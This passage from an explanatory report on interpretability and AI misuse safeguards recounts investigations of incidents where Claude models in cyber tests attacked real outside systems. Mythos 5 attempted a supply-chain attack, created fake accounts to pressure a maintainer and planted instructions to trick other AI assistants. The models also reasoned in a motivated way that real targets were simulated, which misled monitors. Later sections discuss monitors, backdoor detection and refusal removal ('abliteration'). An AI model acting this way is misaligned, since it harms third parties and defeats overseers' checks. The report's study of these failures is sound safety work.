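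The investigators also applied NLAs to the answers Mythos 5 gave when they interrupted a replay to ask whether it was doing harm. In 103 of 2,430 answers that described its actions as harmless and its surroundings as simulated (4%), the NLA repeatedly described the model as rationalising. To reduce the risk of counting invented descriptions, the investigators included an answer only if descriptions of rationalising appeared at ten or more tokens in at least three of five NLA runs. One description read "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that this may describe the text rather than reveal a motive, since the model was writing an argument for carrying on.

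The second case involved an unreleased research model and had a comparison group. The investigators asked the model whether it would proceed if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 210 answers it said no but then carried on with its task, and 10 of these gave a stable signal of rationalisation. Answers in which the model accepted that the target was real and stopped gave no reliable signal. This makes it less likely that the NLA mentions rationalisation at random. The innocent reading remains possible, though, because the answers in which the model stopped contained no argument for continuing that the NLA could have described.

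This second model had looked better in transcripts than it was. It had lost its assigned target when the machine shut down on schedule, then spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that the internet was a replica. It broke into one outside system, but eventually recognised the name of a real company and stopped. When the investigators replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, so it may have stopped by luck.

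The third model, Claude Opus 4.7, was mistaken about what it had permission to do, and its text was enough to show this without reading its activations. It had found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one in its exercise. It described the company's website as real but assumed that the site was part of the exercise. In replays, adding a record showing that the business was years old made no difference. Adding a banner that prohibited access cut the share of replays in which the model acted against the site from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit note from the operator cut it to zero.

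Anthropic has examined the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in less depth. The model accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command did not work. It tried to end the task seven more times, and broke into an outside system between attempts.

Even in the Mythos 5 case, Anthropic trusts the model's written reasoning and answers to questions more than its interpretability results, because researchers have more experience with the first two kinds of evidence. This is slightly awkward, since the investigation began with doubts about whether the written reasoning was honest, and such reasoning is becoming less informative as models improve. The replays are the strongest evidence in the report because they don't depend on the model being honest or on researchers reading its activations correctly, although a replay can never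 perfectly reproduce the original setting.

### The British investigation

The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar incident in July 2026. It had deliberately allowed internet access in its hacking tests, as it normally did at the time. The institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models and found harmful actions against real people or organisations in 10 runs. Of the 19 such actions, 17 came from Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs.

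In the most serious run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which targets a victim through software it relies on. The model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. It also planted instructions meant to trick other people's AI coding assistants. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that, as of August, AISI did not yet know when the model had understood that its actions were real.

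In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried to answer that question for the institute. During long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary so that it doesn't run out of space. The investigators edited the summary from just before the attack, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue in a simulated environment, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

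After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. But it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the investigators added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 samples. This broadly agrees with Anthropic's replays, in which evidence did little to stop the model but a plain statement mostly worked.

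Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the model's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. Mythos 5 often pointed to a file in the project named CLAUDE.md, which contains instructions for an AI coding assistant, and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent, but human programmers who use such assistants have the same file. The investigators listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and found that Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model they tested did. Every invalid argument they observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Weaker Claude models made fewer of these errors, so a lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. The investigators concluded that Mythos 5 was probably engaging in "motivated reasoning", most likely in order to complete its task.

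They reached this conclusion mainly from the model's written reasoning, its answers and its behaviour in replays. They acknowledge that the reasoning and answers come from the model under investigation and that it is unclear how to verify them. Anthropic's activation evidence concerns a different incident but points to the same conclusion. Neither investigation established that Mythos 5 knew the truth and concealed it. A model could also produce one-sided arguments out of a habit learned in training, without having reached the opposite conclusion anywhere in its computation.

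The institute then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%. The newer Claude models did so in 1% or less. They also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, so the investigators could not tell how much of the improvement was real. When Opus 5 held back, it mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. When Mythos 5 held back, it mostly mentioned practical obstacles, such as failing to create an account, so it might attack more often where the obstacles are smaller.

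### Monitors that believed the model

Biased reasoning can mislead a text monitor as well as people who read the transcript later. When Anthropic ran one of its internal monitors on the PyPI incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning does not always help. In the research model's case, the monitor then flagged nothing, perhaps because the actions alone did not make the harm clear.

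Anthropic's misuse classifiers, which include probes, would have stopped all three incidents it studied in depth. They flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, even when they scored only the model's actions. However, they also flagged many turns before the models reached the internet, and they flagged the exercise itself within the first 7,000 tokens. They detected hacking, which was the assigned task, and could not distinguish practice targets from real ones. This is why developers switch such classifiers off during hacking tests.

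### Looking for the cause in training

Explaining what a model did in one transcript does not explain how it came to behave that way. Anthropic searched the training records of Mythos 5 and found that the model had sometimes excused reckless or dishonest actions because a website was only simulated, which was true in training. These episodes made up about 0.025% of the total and became less common as training continued, so training did not obviously reward the habit.

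Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5 probably made things worse. One version was trained on tasks designed to teach it to respect limits, including impossible tasks where only accepting failure was rewarded. Anthropic chose the other, partly because employees found it more usable. Alignment tests had shown only a small difference between the two.

After the incidents, the investigators took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and gave it a broader set of these tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, its average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have left the tasks out. It has not found a single root cause and does not fully understand why the problem was so severe in Mythos 5.

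## Deciding how far to rely on interpretability

When Anthropic investigated Mythos 5, it gave its readings of the model's activations less weight than the transcripts. Anyone offered evidence from inside a model must likewise decide how much to rely on it. A sensible first question is whether a method that takes less effort would have worked as well.

### Comparison with cheaper methods

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this comparison for sparse autoencoders in 2025. They built classifiers to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on prompts unlike the training data. The autoencoders did worse than ordinary linear probes, which are much simpler. They should have had an advantage on this test, because a classifier based on a feature that really represented harmful intent should keep working when the wording and subject change.

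A method that performs worse on its own might still improve a better one when the two are combined. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested this and found no way of combining autoencoders with standard methods that consistently beat combinations of standard methods alone. Autoencoders had also looked promising for spotting poor-quality data and misleading correlations, but simple alternatives did about as well. A companion post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, describes how the researchers repeatedly got an encouraging result, looked hard for a strong baseline, and saw the advantage disappear.

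Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that these failures concern only one kind of use. Autoencoders may be poor at acting on concepts that researchers already know, yet very good at discovering concepts that nobody has thought of. A developer who wants to catch malware requests can label some examples and train a probe, but new kinds of misuse provide no examples to label until someone notices them, so an autoencoder might help find them. Even then, a fair test would compare the autoencoder with a language model that reads the same conversations and sorts them into groups.

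Probes also have alternatives that take little extra computation. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tried to detect hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. They gave 500 trivia questions to seven models with 117 million to 7 billion weights. For each model, they compared a probe with "output confidence", the probability the model assigned to the words of its own answer. The software already computes these probabilities, so using them requires no training.

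The probe did better than confidence only in the two smallest models, by 0.032 and 0.008 on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Confidence did better in the other five, by 0.023 to 0.101. (The abstract gives the largest gap as 0.157, which doesn't match the results table.) The probe's remaining advantage is that it can give a score before the model has written anything, which would help a developer who wants to stop a bad answer instead of retracting it. But the early signal was weak, and after a standard correction for testing several models, the evidence that it was strongest before the first word held up in only one.

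The researchers then tried to correct the wrong answers by steering along a direction derived from the probe's data. They tried six strengths in each of the seven models and did not correct a single answer. So a direction that helps detect an error may be useless for fixing it. I would be careful about concluding more than that, because they steered at only one layer and one position at a time, and steering can't supply a fact that the model never learned. An exact zero is also a little suspicious, because they got the same result when the model chose its words partly at random, which would normally turn a few wrong answers into right ones by luck.

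Output confidence is no use for detecting misuse, because a model can write malware very confidently. For this task, the alternative to an interpretability probe is a text monitor, which takes far more compute to run and was not much more accurate in Google DeepMind's tests.

Other methods have a weaker record. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) cites AxBench, a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often steered models better than interpretability methods did. The evidence on auditing is mixed. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) cites work in which activation oracles gave auditing agents no clear benefit. Natural language autoencoders did help such agents, but in a game that may have favoured this method.

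### Five criteria for an explanation

An explanation can beat a baseline and still be false. For example, a classifier might catch most malware requests by responding to programming jargon. Barez and colleagues therefore propose five criteria for judging claims about a model's internals: attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability.

Take the claim "this feature detects requests for malware", and suppose that the researchers making it also believe the model uses the feature to decide when to refuse. Most of the tests depend on one measurement. The researchers record how likely the model is to refuse a request, then run it again with the feature's activation replaced by a reference value, such as its average on ordinary text. The effect of the feature is

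s = M(normal run) − M(run with the feature replaced)

where M is the probability of refusal. If that probability falls from 90% to 30%, s is 0.6. The figures in this example are invented.

*Attribution faithfulness* means that the importance a method assigns to the feature matches the feature's measured effect. Researchers often estimate importance with a quick calculation, because replacing every component in turn would take too long. They can check the estimates by calculating s for a sample of requests and comparing the two sets of numbers. If the method rates the feature as crucial to refusing a keylogger request, but replacing the feature changes almost nothing, the estimate is wrong for that request.

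*Completeness* is how much of the behaviour the feature accounts for. The researchers might find a meaningful effect on 700 of 1,000 malware requests. The model must be handling the other 300 in some other way, perhaps because they are in another language or look like debugging. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that an explanation of average behaviour can miss a pathway active only on unusual or adversarial prompts, and recommends testing with prompts designed to expose such pathways. Attackers write unusual prompts on purpose, so a high average is weak evidence that the explanation covers their prompts.

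*Stability* means that the finding survives changes that shouldn't matter. If the researchers train the autoencoder again from a different random starting point, a similar feature should appear. The effect should also stay about the same when they reword a request. Barez and colleagues measure this as

consistency = 1 − (variance of s) / (average of s²)

If s is 0.6 for two wordings of a request and 0 for a third, the consistency is about 0.67, but an attacker would want to use the third wording.

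*Causal validity* has three parts. Necessity is the share of the behaviour that disappears without the feature, here 1 − 0.3/0.9, or about 0.67. Sufficiency is the share that remains when the researchers keep the feature and replace everything else. A single feature would almost certainly have low sufficiency, because a model needs many others to read the sentence. Specificity compares the effect on malware refusals with the effects on other behaviour. Suppose replacing the feature also reduces refusals of weapons requests by 0.5 and changes ordinary programming answers by 0.1. The specificity is then 0.6/(0.6 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.5, and a better label for the feature might be "harmful requests". The researchers should repeat these tests on randomly chosen features as a control.

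*Human interpretability* means that people can use the explanation. The researchers could ask volunteers to predict which new requests the model will refuse, and give the feature's label to only half of the volunteers. If both groups do equally well, the label did not help, even if it sounds clear.

The criteria can conflict, and so can different measures of the same criterion. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a small example to prove that any two of three faithfulness measures can rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders. A researcher who tries all three and reports only the most flattering one could make a poor explanation look good. Choosing the measure before seeing the results would prevent this.

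Barez and colleagues want researchers to report all five, though they concede that this takes a lot of resources and that any passing threshold is somewhat arbitrary. I think the priorities should depend on the use. A monitor doesn't need causal validity, because a feature that merely accompanies malware requests can still flag them, as long as it keeps doing so when attackers change their wording. Stability and completeness matter most for monitoring. Steering the model or deleting the feature does require causal validity. A regulator deciding whether a model is safe needs completeness above all, which is the hardest to establish.

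### Why finding nothing is weak evidence of safety

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model contains a backdoor, and searches with a method that would find one 30% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a backdoor falls only to about 7%. With a method that works 90% of the time, it would fall to about 1%. The value of a clean result therefore depends almost entirely on the method's detection rate, which nobody knows for real models. Researchers can use auditing games to estimate the rate for flaws they planted, but flaws that arise in other ways may be harder or easier to find.

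Barez and colleagues give the example of a team that examines 30% of a model's computation and reports that it found no circuit for deception. The circuit could be in the other 70%, and in practice the team might not know that it had covered 30%. In another example, a team inspects the 1,000 autoencoder features that look most relevant to malicious behaviour. A feature with a harmless label could still contribute to deception, and the team would not have looked at it.

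Many tools add a further problem because they study a stand-in for the model. A sparse autoencoder can rebuild the model's activations quite well without finding the concepts the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested this on artificial data with known features. Three of the four leading designs accounted for about 71% of the variance in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. A team searching one of these autoencoders for a particular feature would probably have missed it, even though it was present in the data.

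A good explanation of a behaviour can also turn out to be incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe three studies of networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract algebra. The first, in 2023, worked out an algorithm that the networks seemed to use. A 2024 study argued that this account was incomplete and proposed another, and a 2025 study showed that both were incomplete. All three were careful studies, and the networks were far simpler than a commercial language model.

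False confidence often starts with ordinary research habits. Researchers show the examples that worked, and a neat label makes a feature more persuasive even when the label is wrong. Early results can also mislead researchers who want a method to succeed, as happened in the autoencoder tests. A company with a release date has even less reason to look for a stronger baseline.

Methods that work in the laboratory can also fail in use without anyone noticing. A steering direction may stop working on new kinds of text, or a monitor's features may stop tracking the concept they were chosen to detect, and neither failure produces an error message. A developer who sees fewer flags from the monitor may conclude that misuse has fallen. One way to detect a failing monitor is to keep testing it on known attacks.

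Barez and colleagues also recommend reporting what the search covered. "No deception circuit exists" would become "no deception circuit was found" among the components with the top 10% of importance scores. The narrower claim is less reassuring, but others can check it. I would also report how often the same method found planted flaws in similar models. Without that rate, readers can't tell whether the model is free of flaws or the search missed them.

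### The case against mechanistic interpretability

Some critics doubt that better standards would be enough. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued in a 2025 article that mechanistic interpretability is largely a misguided quest. One of their reasons was that, over more than a decade, a series of methods had attracted excitement and money and then disappointed. Google DeepMind's result on sparse autoencoders was a recent example.

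Their other reason is that language models are complex. As with a brain or the weather, nobody can usefully predict a model's behaviour by following every small part. An explanation short enough for a person to understand would omit nearly everything in the model, and the omissions might be important. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to work from the top down, looking for patterns across many activations that correspond to something like honesty, rather than studying individual neurons and circuits. Hendrycks had helped develop that approach.

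The argument from complexity is convincing against explaining a whole model, but less so against finding one mechanism at a time. Doctors can treat diabetes because they understand what insulin does, although nobody can explain the whole body. The top-down approach also includes much of what currently works against misuse. For example, a probe for harmful intent detects a pattern across many activations, and its developer doesn't need to know which circuits produced the pattern. Using such a probe is therefore consistent with everything Hendrycks and Hiscott say.

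Interpretability's record has improved a little since its critics wrote. Shone and Dunlap found where several unlearned models were blocking answers, which retraining tests alone could not show. If that finding leads to a better unlearning method, it will be a good answer to the critics.

### Judging research by what people do with it

Orgad and colleagues accept much of the complaint about results but propose a different remedy. They think the field mainly lacks a way of recognising success. Researchers compare interpretability methods with one another, when they should compare them with prompting, fine-tuning and other ordinary tools. They call research "actionable" if it leads someone to take a decision outside interpretability that they would not otherwise have taken. They judge it by how precisely the researchers specify the action and how well they test whether it works.

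Misuse probes do well by this standard. They lead to a specific action (sending a request to a second monitor), and several companies have measured the outcome. Anthropic's catalogue of 30 million features does less well, because the number doesn't require anyone to act differently. Research that found a feature for malware and suggested it "could inform safety work" would score close to zero on both action and outcome.

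Reviewers in the field seem to share the concern. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who described the work as not actionable enough. Orgad and colleagues admit that many lines of research lack decisive evidence of outperforming the alternatives, and that the successes listed in their paper are a small part of the literature. They also point out that most methods require access to a model's weights, while the models that cause the most concern are often proprietary.

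David Bau, an interpretability researcher, defends curiosity-driven research because nobody can yet tell which techniques will be useful. Orgad and colleagues agree that not every project has to produce useful results quickly. This concession makes their position easier to accept but harder to disprove, since a failed method can always be called exploratory. Their test is a good one, and only a few methods have passed it so far. The teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic moved towards practical goals for similar reasons.

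### Building models that people can read

Yang would avoid much of this argument by building readable checkpoints into the model from the start. External tools make their own approximation errors, so an auditor can't always tell whether an odd result comes from the model or the tool. A built-in checkpoint doesn't add this kind of error, because the rest of the computation depends on the value it contains.

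Yang does not want to make the whole model readable, because the model would lose most of its capacity. With superposition, the number of concepts a model can represent grows exponentially with the length of its activation lists. If each direction could have only one meaning, the number would grow only in proportion to that length. The neuron studies of 2026 suggest that models may rely less on superposition than people thought. If so, Yang's compromise might give up more readability than it needs to.

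Misuse poses a more basic difficulty, I think, because a program can check whether a refund is too large, but harmful intent is not a number it can check. Yang distinguishes knowledge governed by exact rules, such as whether code is valid, from knowledge based on degrees of similarity, such as whether two words mean nearly the same thing. Judging whether a request for a network scan is part of an attack looks much more like the second kind, which Yang would leave to the opaque parts of the model. Checkpoints might still help with an agent's actions. For example, one that showed the address an agent was about to connect to could have helped in the incidents where Claude models left their exercises.

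An open-weight model would still have its checkpoints after someone downloaded it, but that user would control them and could change a value as easily as an auditor could.

### Dual use

Knowing how a model refuses requests can help a developer strengthen its refusals or help someone else remove them. Barez and colleagues say that most methods in the field have this kind of dual use. Steering can bring out harmful behaviour as well as suppress it, and a technique for correcting a false fact in a model's weights can also insert one.

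Hugging Face hosts more than 9,000 models labelled "abliterated" in their names, meaning they have been altered to stop refusing requests. That count leaves out any altered models whose names don't mention the change. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that is still true, an altered model that anyone can download may now give help that a closed model refused to give last year. Nobody knows how many of the people who downloaded altered models used them to cause harm.

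Interpretability is only partly responsible for the removal of refusals from models, since people can also remove them with ordinary further training. Research on how refusal works has probably made removal cheaper and easier, so people with less skill can do it. This is a harm, especially because someone who removes refusals from a model once can share the modified model with anyone.

Published interpretability research tends to help defenders most with closed models, because a company can run a probe on its own servers, where an attacker cannot read the activations or switch the probe off. Attackers have that access to open-weight models, so the research tends to help them most there, although it also gives users some protection by letting them check a download for planted behaviour or test whether unlearning worked. I think the benefits of publishing outweigh the risks while the most capable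 models stay closed, though less clearly as open models catch up.

Barez and colleagues reject a general restriction on interpretability research because outsiders need access to published work to find its mistakes. They recommend telling a developer about a weakness before publishing it, and withholding details when the danger is serious enough. They also suggest testing safeguards against people who know exactly how the safeguards work. A company could follow both pieces of advice by publishing its monitor's error rates while keeping the monitor's weights secret.

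Developers can misuse these methods as well. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that techniques for controlling what a model says would also help a government suppress information. Filtering the training data requires the most money and expertise, while controls applied as the model runs are comparatively cheap and easy to change. A probe for malware requests and a probe for political dissent could differ only in their training examples. Keeping the most capable models closed doesn't prevent this, because the company that runs the model chooses the examples.

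### Where interpretability fits among the safeguards

GovAI's August 2026 report describes five practices that developers use against extreme misuse. It uses that term mainly for cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks by non-state groups. The table adds my assessment of how much each practice depends on interpretability.

| Practice | Where it applies | Role of interpretability |
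|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | The model | Minor aid |
| Post-training techniques, such as training a model to refuse | The model | Aid, mostly for checking results |
| Monitoring | Deployment | Main tool for the first check, aid after that |
| Access control | Deployment | Irrelevant |
| Evaluations before release | Governance | Aid, sometimes an important one |

Developers filter training data almost entirely with keyword searches and small classifiers, but interpretability can help them decide what to filter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggests tracing a risky ability back to the training examples that produced it, so that developers can leave out similar examples next time. It also warns that experiments on training data are expensive and slow, which limits how often developers could do this.

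A developer can use post-training to make a model refuse without understanding how refusal works inside it. Interpretability becomes useful afterwards, particularly for checking unlearning, because a model may score well and still have the knowledge it was meant to lose. A developer with little money should probably try the retraining test first, then search the activations if the result is unclear.

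Interpretability has become a standard part of monitoring. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, lists linear probes alongside content filters and prompted language models in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025). A cascade is a good use of an imperfect method, because a text monitor can check what the probe flags and filter out false alarms. I would not ban someone on a probe's score alone.

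Access control depends on who the user is, and activations don't reveal that. A flag from a probe may lead a company to review an account, but the company still has to check identities, verify employers and secure logins by other means.

Evaluations before release are mostly black-box. Interpretability matters more when a model may recognise that it is being tested, as Sonnet 4.5 did, because better prompts alone may not show how it would behave outside a test. Evaluators can use interpretability findings as grounds to distrust a reassuring score, but not yet as grounds to skip the test.

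The International AI Safety Report describes how developers combine safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. This works best when the safeguards make different mistakes. If two monitors each miss 10% of attacks, together they miss 1% if their misses are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same attacks. Developers who add a probe to a text monitor should therefore measure how many attacks get past both, including attacks by people who know that both are there.
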